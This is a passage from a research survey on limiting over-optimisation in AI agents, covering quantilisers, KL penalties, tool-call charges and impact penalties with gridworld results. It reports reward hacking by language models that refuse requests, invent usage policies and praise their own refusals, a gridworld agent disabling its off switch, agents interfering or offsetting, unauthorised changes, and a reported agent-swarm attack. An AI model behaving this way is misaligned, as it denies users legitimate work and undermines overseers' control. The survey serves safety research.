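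In the one-in-a-million example, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes the drastic action with probability 1 in 10,000. That probability would be the same if the action earned 20 billion points, because the quantiliser uses reward only to rank actions. Its divergence from the reference policy is log 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent that maximised reward under a KL limit of 4.6 nats would take the drastic action 38% of the time. The KL limit restricts an average over all actions, so the agent can use nearly all of the limit on one action, whereas quantilisation restricts each action separately.

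A quantiliser can't make much use of an excellent action that the reference policy would rarely take. If the one-in-a-million action were a cure for a disease, a 0.01-quantiliser would find it once in 10,000 attempts. The guarantee also depends on how safe the reference distribution is. If people cause a serious accident once in 1,000 actions, the same quantiliser could cause one in every ten. Taylor noted that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

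Repeated choices weaken the bound. If an agent quantilises each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilising the whole sequence at once keeps the factor at 10, but then the agent can improve very little on any single decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions made over time and gives an efficient algorithm. It relies on an assumption similar to treating the harm from each step as independent, which excludes harms that arise only from a combination of actions.

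*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the guarantees of quantilisation, imitation and maximisation. It divides an action's true value into the stated reward and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part can be very bad but there is a limit to how good it can be, a quantiliser gives the best guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good but its harm is limited, either imitation or maximisation gives a better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation guarantees anything.

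Carey tested this on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, using human demonstrations as the reference. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilisers performed better on the designer's real objective. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task the theoretical guarantee covered. The quantilisers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the policies in the theorems.

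### Over-optimisation in current language models

Some developers now train language models without a KL penalty, including those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Over-optimisation is still a problem, however. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used a reward model alone, the score it gave rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. They got better results by having a language model periodically inspect the answers and write penalties for specific bad habits. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages any departure from the reference policy, including improvements.

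In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. They treated the ratings of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller models on those ratings to serve as judges. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, models trained to score well with these judges did so increasingly, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell.

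Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring did very well even when gpt-oss-120b evaluated them, but they did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their main runs because they hadn't found that it improved performance. The main runs therefore show what happens without the penalty, and the only evidence against the penalty is that they saw no benefit from it.

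*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests the penalty more directly, in training where a program checks the answers and some wrong answers pass. Every answer that passes earns the same reward, so the formula for the best policy predicts that the probabilities of these answers will all rise by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that passes 10% of the time, and a failing answer 60% of the time. At λ = 1 the first two figures become 48% and 16%, and at λ = 0.3 they become 71% and 24%. Whatever the penalty's weight, there are three correct answers for every wrong one that passes.

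Training without the penalty can change that ratio in either direction. In one experiment, training reduced exploitation of the checker below this baseline, and accuracy reached 97.8%. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 removed the improvement and lowered accuracy to 82.1%. *Wrong the Same Way* concludes that the penalty is "not a free defense", because it helps only if the reference policy's mix of passing answers is better than the mix training would reach without it.

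## Language-model agents that are charged for acting

A KL penalty discourages a language model from writing what its reference policy would rarely write. Developers of agents, which are language models that can search the web, run programs or edit files, often use a simpler penalty based on how much the agent does. These penalties can remove a lot of waste, sometimes with no loss of accuracy. But agents trained with them have also learned to stop using tools they needed, and the penalties are a poor measure of whether an agent has done something without permission.

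### What counts as an action

A language-model agent works in a loop. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. A designer can penalize the agent for each token it writes, each tool call, or each turn (one pass through the loop).

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that each call adds to the model's processing on every later turn, because its result stays in the text the model processes. If each result is 1,000 tokens long and the model makes one call per turn, it processes 55,000 tokens of results over ten calls and 210,000 over twenty. Doubling the number of calls therefore nearly quadruples this part of the processing, while the total from a flat charge per call only doubles.

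Each kind of charge favours a different way of working. Suppose an agent has to read ten files. Writing a call takes 50 tokens, reasoning takes another 50 in each turn, and writing a script that reads all ten files takes 150.

| Way of working | Calls | Turns | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ten calls in one turn | 10 | 1 | 550 |
| One call that runs a script | 1 | 1 | 200 |

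A charge per turn encourages the agent to bundle its calls into fewer turns, but not to make fewer calls. A charge per call is the same however much the call does, so it favours a few large actions over many small ones, as in the splitting example. Here, it favours the script. A charge per token favours whatever is shortest to write. The agent reads the same ten files in every row, and a script that deleted them would incur about the same charge as one that read them.

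In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) used examples instead of a charge to train small models to bundle several dependent calls into one turn. On familiar tasks, the bundling agent succeeded as often as it did with one call per turn, and it took 41% fewer turns containing actions. But an agent that bundles its calls commits to the later ones before seeing the result of the first.

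### How the charge enters training

Developers have a good reason to penalize tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models trained only for correct final answers came to use tools more often than the problems could require, by the paper's estimate.

Ye and colleagues used a judge model to examine 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools. The judge classified 68% of all tool calls as ones the agent could have dropped or merged with another, and 83% of the attempts contained at least one such call.

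The simplest correction is an action penalty, which subtracts λ times the cost of acting from the reward for the outcome. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) uses such a reward and adds a bonus for using the tools that a task requires. Without a safeguard like this bonus, an agent can score higher by failing after a few calls than by succeeding after many. If success earns 1 point and each call subtracts 0.1, an agent that succeeds after 12 calls scores −0.2, while one that gives up at once scores 0.

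The usual training method can make this worse. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The standard version also divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 calls. Their scores are −2λ, −4λ, −6λ and −8λ, and after this adjustment they become

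1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

When every attempt in a group fails, the penalty weight λ cancels out, so training pushes the agent toward the shortest failure just as hard at λ = 0.001 as at λ = 0.1. The weight affects the trade-off between calls and success only in groups that contain both successes and failures. Even a tiny penalty can therefore teach the agent to give up sooner on tasks that are too hard for it at first.

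Penalising a language model for tool calls risks the same standing-still trap. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may discourage exploration and leave a model that avoids tools. It also cites work on the instability that naive length penalties cause, and on rewards that favour shorter answers among the correct ones. As a similar precaution, the developers of MiMo-V2.6 deducted reward for length only on problems where enough attempts succeeded.

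### What charges per call have saved

One of the best-known methods, OTC-PO (2025), adds a tool-use penalty to the training objective. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as removing redundant calls without sacrificing correct answers, but *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports an example in which accuracy fell by 14.2%. *AdaTIR* also reports that its own method, which accounts for problem difficulty, cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems. These figures come from a competitor, and they show little about long tasks because they are for a small model that could make at most one call per problem.

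According to Ye and colleagues, OTC-PO compares each attempt with the fewest tool calls used in any correct attempt from the same group. This standard tightens as the agent improves. Once the agent usually needs four calls, a single success with three makes four count as excessive, and a lucky guess with none makes any call count as excessive. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, partway through training it drifted toward making no calls.

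Their alternative, CARE-PO, gives each task a budget B before training starts, based on an estimate of how many calls the task needs. It also gives each task a checklist of evidence that the agent should find. The cost of an attempt is

u = (calls + repeated calls)/B + (share of the evidence missing),

so a repeated call counts twice. The score is

V × [1 + 0.5 tanh(s(1 − u))],

where s sets how steeply the score falls as the cost rises. V is 1 for a success. For a failure, it is less than a third of the share of evidence found. The bracket always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so every success scores at least 0.5 and every failure scores less than that. An agent that fails without calling anything scores zero, and one that guesses correctly without calling anything pays as if it had used its whole budget.

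Ye and colleagues also add a recorded successful attempt to each group. If all the agent's own attempts fail without finding evidence, the recorded success raises the group's average, so training discourages failures that involved no calls.

They trained models of three sizes, each with a low-effort and a high-effort setting that the user selects in the prompt. On GAIA, five of the six combinations made fewer calls than the untrained model and solved more tasks. The sixth solved as many with 58.6% fewer calls. None of the models stopped calling tools. On four other question-answering benchmarks, the largest and smallest models kept or improved their success rate with fewer calls, but the middle one lost accuracy at both settings. So even a carefully designed charge may lead an agent to drop calls it needs.

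Much of the difficulty seems to lie in choosing which tool calls to drop. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested agents in 18 simulated environments and found that prompts meant to limit tool use reduced accuracy the most per avoided call when tasks were hard. The researchers then used the model's internal state before it answered to predict whether the task needed a tool, and steered the model accordingly. This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%, while the best alternatives with similar accuracy cut calls by 4.2%.

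### A free allowance

A designer can also penalize only the actions beyond a set number. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, where they trained an agent to interview simulated patients. The turn penalty was zero if the agent took fewer than 30 turns. It was 0.1 at 30 turns, rose linearly to 1.0 at 40, and stayed at 1.0 for longer interviews.

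The agent's reward was three times its clinical score (0 to 1), minus the turn penalty and other penalties. Each turn between 30 and 40 added 0.09 to the turn penalty, so a question during those turns was worth asking if it raised the clinical score by at least 0.03. Before turn 30, any question that helped at all was worth asking. A penalty of 0.025 per turn from the start would also reach 1.0 by turn 40, but it would give the agent a reason to skip routine questions that rarely change a diagnosis. The largest turn penalty was smaller than the 1.5 penalty for missing a critical question.

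An absolute-value penalty stops an agent from acting when little is at stake. An allowance has the opposite effect, protecting small amounts of useful work and discouraging only long campaigns. In this study, though, turns after the 40th added no further penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty with no maximum for this reason. CARE-PO's penalty also flattens out. With s = 1, a call adds about a hundredth as much penalty when the agent has used four times its budget as when it has used its budget once, and CARE-PO relies on a hard limit of 20 calls to restrain the agent further.

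Schmidgall and colleagues then tested the agent on psychiatrists who played patients, with no turn limit. It took a median of 60 turns and once took 165, while the model it was trained from took a median of 8. The flat part of the penalty may have contributed to the longer interviews, but the interface and patients also differed from those in training, and the researchers did not separate these effects. The extra turns were not clearly wasted, since independent psychiatrists scored the trained agent higher in 76.7% of the paired interviews, although the size of its advantage did not correlate significantly with the number of extra turns. The agent still missed at least one critical question in 60.6% of a separate set of simulated interviews.

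### Charging for harm instead of effort

*The Helpful Agent Problem* tests charging an agent for its actions' effects on other people. Two agents work in a shared code repository, each with its own task and files. An agent that needs a change to the other's file has to ask a reviewer, who stops responding after the first two tasks. The file's owner can still make the change, which the researchers call a favour. In the trap tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's software, but a more careful change would serve the requester without harming anyone.

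The researchers applied the penalty through the agents' instructions, not through training. Each agent earned 10 points for every test its own work passed. Under the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for every failed test of the absent teams' software, and they saw a record of these losses before each task. In two other conditions, the agents lost no points but received a report on the damage from the previous task. The raw report listed the failed tests and the files responsible, and the causal report also identified the exact change that caused each failure.

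Each condition covered 200 trap tasks, so the published percentages convert to these counts:

| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless | Requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Raw report | 165 | 42 | 123 | 83.0% |
| Causal report | 174 | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty nearly halved the share of favours that did harm, but it also made favours less common. The requesters' success fell by the same amount, because they could almost never finish without a favour. Even so, the number of harmful favours halved, and the number of harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. But the causal report reduced harm almost as much and led to 31 more harmless favours than the penalty did. The agents appear to have needed information about the damage more than a penalty for causing it. This evidence comes from one model and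 20 runs per condition.

In some cases, the penalised agents found a safer way to help. Without the penalty, one agent raised a limit for every service in the repository, but with the penalty it created a separate setting for the service that needed it. Another agent made a harmless change without the penalty but only endorsed the same proposal with it, and the requester kept asking the absent reviewer for approval.

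In the same experiment, cutting the owner's budget from 15 turns per task to 8 halved the share of tasks in which it did a favour, from 86% to 43%, but the share of favours that did harm stayed about the same. With 4 turns, owners did no favours. When the researchers told them to help, they did favours in 87% of tasks, so they had been capable of helping within that budget. Limiting turns reduced help of every kind, while the penalty on harm changed which kind of help the agents gave.

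Recording a failed tool call can make an agent more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found this effect in tests of six much smaller models. When the models chose among four calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the model's context, and an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the text with a description of the failure eliminated exact repeats. Some persistence in small agents may therefore be copying.

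### Why counting calls does not measure overreach

If an agent loses 0.01 points for every call, it loses a full point for a hundred harmless reads but only 0.01 points for one unauthorised refund. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) found that a swarm of its agents had likely carried out an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* cites the incident as a case of unauthorised coordination between agents.

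A single wrong call can also be hard to notice or undo. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents made in simulated tasks. In one case, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the tool returned a success message. The researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 errors, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and could not settle the other 57. Where they could identify exactly when an error became impossible to fix, it was at the erroneous action itself.

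A charge per call could discourage the checking and correction that a cautious agent ought to do. In one example, an agent needed 14 calls to fix an error and tell the user, even though it knew where the error was. The charge for that repair would be 14 times the charge for the mistake.

To teach agents to distinguish between tool calls, Kovalenko and Redchych labelled each tool by its effect, such as reading data, changing it reversibly, or doing something irreversible like sending an email or paying for an order. They trained models on examples in which the agent asks the user to confirm before any irreversible call. On office tasks like those in training, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 53% to 99%, and its irreversible calls without confirmation fell from 94 in 498 tasks to none.

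The habit transferred poorly to an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. The table shows results for 547 shopping tasks.

| Training | Success | Unconfirmed irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Office examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| More of the same examples | 83.7% | 24 |
| Office examples, then preference training | 67.1% | 5 |
| Office examples that include declining | 77.9% | 42 |

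The office examples improved success but more than tripled the unconfirmed calls. The model had not seen the effect labels, and Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that it had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions reduced the unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19.

Preference training used pairs of turns, one good and one with a specific mistake, such as acting when the agent should have asked. It reduced unconfirmed calls to 5, but success was 16.6 points lower than after the same amount of further training on examples. Results from a related method, which directly lowers the probability of the bad turn, show how this kind of loss can happen. Some of its pairs discouraged handling items one at a time when a single call could handle them all, and success at adding several items to a cart in the shop fell from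 96% to 30%.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to counting calls. Its training examples included tasks where the right tool was missing and the agent had to decline. In the shop, the agent trained on them made 0.37 fewer calls per task than the one trained on the ordinary office examples, but its unconfirmed irreversible calls rose from 24 to 42. It was gentler as measured by the number of calls, but it more often spent the user's money without asking.

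A designer could use effect labels to set penalties, with none for reads and a large one for refunds. A large enough reward would still outweigh the penalty for an unauthorised refund. Kovalenko and Redchych avoid this in their evaluation by requiring confirmation, so a task with any unconfirmed irreversible call counts as a failure, however well the agent did the rest.

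## Penalising changes in the world

An action penalty counts only effort, so it heavily discourages digging over a vegetable bed, which takes hours of hard work and disturbs nobody, but barely discourages pressing a button that opens a dam's floodgates. An impact penalty avoids this by penalising changes to the world. However, the designer has to define what counts as a change, and some natural definitions give an agent new reasons to act forcefully.

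A higher weight on effort doesn't solve the problem. Suppose pressing the button takes 1 newton of force, the digging takes 1,000 strokes of 200 newtons, and the penalty is λ times the squared force of each action. The penalty is then λ for pressing the button and 40 million λ for the digging. If opening the floodgates earned 10 points, λ would have to be above 10 to deter the agent from pressing the button, and the penalty for the digging would then be over 400 million points. An action penalty also can't discourage harm that comes from doing nothing, such as letting a bath overflow.

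### Baseline and deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into a baseline, which is the state of affairs used for comparison, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. At every step the agent receives

r − λd(s, b),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, b is the baseline state and d is the deviation.

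The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. For a robot that has spent an hour tidying a room, this is the room an hour ago. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began, which here means the robot had stayed in its cupboard. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action, which here means the robot had tidied as it did but paused for the last step.

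### Armstrong and Levinstein's measures

The baseline in Armstrong and Levinstein is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that a real possibility, they would send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares what it expects of the world if the signal arrived with what it expects if the signal was blocked.

They compare probabilities because even trivial acts can have enormous consequences. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter's changed mood decides an election. Nobody could have predicted this, so serving apricots barely changes each candidate's estimated chance of winning, and the AI's measured impact stays low.

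One of their measures describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values for these variables, the penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

where the maximum runs over all possible V. They hope that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI only estimates the probabilities.

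R can be tiny even when the AI changes the world a great deal, because with so many variables every complete set of values is extremely improbable. Suppose the world with the AI could turn out in 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely ways, and the world without it in 10¹⁰⁰ entirely different ways. R would be only 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Adding up the differences in probability instead of taking the largest would fix this case, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum.

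The choice of variables used to measure impact also matters. Naiff and Goel repeat an objection about an AI whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone would count as trivial compared with that shift.

Armstrong and Levinstein next measure how important it is to know X. They take a large collection of utility functions, including some close to what people value, and find the most that learning X could change the expected value of any of them, whatever other facts are known. An AI has low impact if its existence makes little difference by any of these standards.

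They also consider measuring an AI's impact by how easily its presence can be detected. A person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably had little impact. They imagine an ideal reasoner examining random samples of data from the world 50 years after the AI's start. They ask what share of the data it needs before the evidence for or against the AI's presence exceeds ten to one. If the AI had reorganised the world, a tiny sample would be enough. Their formula sets the penalty equal to this share, which would penalise the most conspicuous AI least, so they presumably meant the penalty to fall as the share rises.

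All these measures also count changes that people want. An AI that helps a laser deflect an asteroid, for example, has an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein get around this with two AIs, one that calculates the laser's horizontal aim and one that calculates its vertical aim. Each AI acts as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and the AI's own answer would change nothing. Since both are in fact running, the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

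### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure they could test on agents in small simulated worlds. They start from the idea that lasting damage removes options. Let reach(s, y) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the fastest route from state s to state y, and let it be 0 if there is no route. The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less. Relative reachability is then

d(s, b) = average over all states y of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

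For every possible state, the formula compares how easily the agent could reach it from the actual state and from the baseline, and it counts only reductions in reachability. Moving a chair adds nothing to the penalty if γ is 1, because the agent can move it back, and adds a little if γ is below 1, because moving it back takes time. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase permanently unreachable.

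An older measure, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. With a starting-state baseline, it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent breaks one vase, so the agent can break ninety-nine more at no extra penalty. Relative reachability does respond to the number of vases, but less than one might expect. Suppose a room contains n vases that the agent can break but not repair. They can be whole or broken in 2ⁿ combinations, and each broken vase halves the number still within reach. With γ at 1, this gives:

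| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 |

The eleventh vase adds only 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps based on human feedback, and suitable weights could make later vases count for more.

### The sushi belt

A conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi one square toward a hungry customer after each of the agent's actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. Stepping into the dish's square would push the dish off the belt, but the agent can reach the goal just as quickly either way.

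Suppose the designer adds a relative reachability penalty with a starting-state baseline. The dish is whole at the start. When the customer eats it, every state that contains the dish becomes unreachable, and the penalty rises even though the agent did nothing to the dish. The agent can prevent this by pushing the dish off the belt, a form of interference that takes away the customer's meal. Without the penalty, the agent had no reason to touch the dish and left it alone most of the time.

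An inaction baseline removes the problem. The customer would also eat the dish if the agent did nothing, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turned the example into a definition. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy scores better than the baseline policy (usually doing nothing) when the task reward is removed and only the term meant to limit side effects remains.

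### The vase on the belt

In another small world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Under an inaction baseline, the vase is broken in the comparison world because the agent did not take it off.

Once the agent has rescued the vase, the actual world differs from the baseline. States with a broken vase are still reachable, but they are a few steps further away, so if γ is below 1 the agent incurs a small penalty at every remaining step. If it puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks, the two worlds match, and the penalty stops. This behaviour is called offsetting. The agent has already collected its 50 points and loses nothing by putting the vase back, so even a penalty of a hundredth of a point per step would be reason enough to do it.

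If γ is 1 and the measure counts only losses, the rescue isn't a loss, because the agent could still break the vase later, so the agent has nothing to offset. If the measure also counts gains, the incentive to offset the rescue returns, because the rescue made states with an intact vase reachable.

Offsetting would matter much more outside a toy world. AXRP host Daniel Filan raised the case of an AI that cures cancer so that people can live longer and do things with their lives. Under an inaction baseline, every patient who survives because of the cure can add to the measured impact, so an agent that had already earned its reward might score higher if the patients died.

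### Comparing with a moment ago

The stepwise baseline prevents this. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, the result is compared with a world in which it paused for that step, so it incurs the penalty once, when it earns the reward. One step later, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so putting it back would count as a new change.

However, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, and it breaks two steps later. By then the vase would break even if the agent paused, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and adds nothing to the penalty. To catch such effects, Krakovna and colleagues use inaction rollouts. They simulate two futures, one in which the agent does nothing after its latest action and one in which it skips that action too, and compare them step by step.

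A difference k steps into the future counts γᵏ times as much as one now. With γ = 0.99, damage that begins after 100 steps counts for about 37% of its full amount, and damage that begins after 1,000 steps counts for about 0.004%. Harm that takes long enough to appear therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty.

### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines and measures in these two worlds and in a third, where a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. The table shows which baselines led to the unwanted behaviour.

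| Measure | Took the dish | Put the vase back | Pushed the box into the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | None | Inaction, if γ < 1 | All |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Inaction, unless γ = 1 and only losses count | None |

Unreachability fails with the box because the agent ends up on the other side of it whichever route it takes and can't restore the original arrangement. Both routes incur the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one. Unreachability succeeds with the dish by accident, also because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did. Attainable utility, a related measure based on how much reward the agent could earn under various goals, gave nearly the same results as relative reachability.

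For each combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on the designer's true objective, which the agent couldn't see. A combination therefore succeeded if any of the eight weights worked and failed completely if none did. The researchers also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. They acknowledge that computing reachability between all pairs of states is impractical in larger worlds.

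In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. With an inaction baseline, it disabled the switch if relative reachability counted only losses, and left it alone if gains counted too. But counting gains had made the agent put the vase back, so no version of relative reachability with an inaction baseline passed both tests.

### The open door

The stepwise baseline did best in these experiments, but Krakovna and colleagues argued against it two years later. Their example is an agent that has to go to the shop. When it opens the front door, the wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door again. A rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs a penalty for opening the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. The agent therefore earns no credit for closing the door and leaves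 it open.

If the baseline is a world in which the agent has done nothing from the beginning, the vase stays intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to this baseline in their revised method, which rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only those that would have been achievable if it had done nothing. In deterministic worlds, this method gives the same incentives as relative reachability. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent took the dish an average of 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 times without a baseline.

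The vase on the belt is still a problem. Krakovna suggested on AXRP handling it through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact instead of for the rescue. In her first version of that world, the agent kept putting the vase back to rescue it again. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for side effects that occur after the task is complete. Such a reward also gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, and many tasks have no clear end.

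They propose using a causal model to separate the consequences of the completed task, which the agent should leave alone, from the side effects of completing it, such as a door left open, which the agent should undo. This could work for tasks with a definite goal state, if the designer has such a model. They leave other tasks as an open problem.

### How a penalty on change can increase force

Suppose the penalty counts a change of size m against the agent, and an action of size a can undo that much of it. The agent pays for the change that remains and for its own effort:

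cost = λ(m − a)² + a².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = mλ/(1 + λ).

So the action grows with the weight, whereas it shrank under an action penalty. A weight of 9 on effort made the agent cover only a tenth of the distance to its target, but the same weight on change makes it undo nine tenths of whatever change is happening. Raising the weight still reduces measured change, but it does so by making the agent work harder.

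With a starting-state baseline, m includes every change in the world, whatever caused it, so the agent has an incentive to keep the whole world as it was at the start. If a change would grow when left alone, as in any unstable system, the agent has to keep acting against it. With an inaction baseline, m is the change made by the agent's own finished work, so reducing m means undoing that work. Naiff and Goel point out that reversing an old change may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that depend on it.

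The sushi experiment can't show how hard an agent would work to interfere, because interfering took no extra steps. It does show that a small penalty can be enough to make the agent interfere in that situation, since the agent took the dish even at the lowest penalty weight, 0.1.

### When doing nothing is a poor comparison

An agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline must represent safe behaviour, and that designing one for continuous control is an unsolved problem. Krakovna and colleagues argue instead that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, because an agent isn't responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. Their argument is convincing for the customer's meal but not for the car, because a driver who lets go of the wheel causes the crash. The 2018 paper had already noted that on a winding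 road, the inaction used in the stepwise comparison always ends in a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

The agent could also be compared with one that hands every decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes this idea to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, who proposed it as a standard for performance, not as a measure of impact. This comparison would suit the car better, because a human driver would stay on the road, but the agent would need to predict what the human would do.

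Rollouts raise a similar problem. If the simulation assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action, a simulated robot that jumps will never prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

Lindner and colleagues also worry about chaotic systems such as the weather, where almost any action eventually changes the details. Comparing two specific futures then shows a large deviation whatever the agent does. A high penalty weight stops the agent from acting, while a low one may let real damage through. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they foresee more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities instead, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, though they knew of no working method for doing so.

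A measure that compares only the probabilities of outcomes can miss an agent's impact. In Krakovna's example on AXRP, a person has a 10% chance of coming in and eating the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi alone whether or not the person comes. But suppose it moves the sushi out of reach whenever the person comes, and destroys it one time in nine when the person doesn't. The sushi still disappears 10% of the time, so the measure finds no impact. Krakovna thinks impact has to be measured against the specific future that would otherwise have happened, but she has no satisfactory way to define that future outside a simulator.

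The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces ten tonnes of oxygen and another produces one tonne of poison, the poison incurs the smaller penalty, and changing the penalty's weight can't reverse that. The same penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. Krakovna agreed on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about what people value.

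### Penalising harm or unauthorised changes

Some newer methods add that information. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse, which the agent judges by estimating the value of states in imagined situations. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the designer rank actions in advance, for example by severity, and counts harm when an action leads to a worse outcome than a lower-ranked one would have. Improvements don't count as harm under either method, so neither penalty gives the agent a reason to undo a successful rescue. Both methods need a good enough measure of what makes an outcome worse.

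*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes the user has authorised for each of 201 office tasks and counts every other change the agent makes, instead of using an inaction baseline. Eleven language models achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite an instruction to ask. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. Many of these changes take a single call, such as a reply to the wrong email.

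This is a test rather than a training penalty, but a penalty based on such lists would avoid both problems with the conveyor belt. The customer eats the sushi, so that wouldn't count against the agent, and putting the vase back would itself be an unauthorised change. The open door would remain a problem, because repairing a mistake could count as a second violation. The lists also record whether a change was permitted but not how serious it was, so a misplaced comment counts the same as a cancelled series of meetings.

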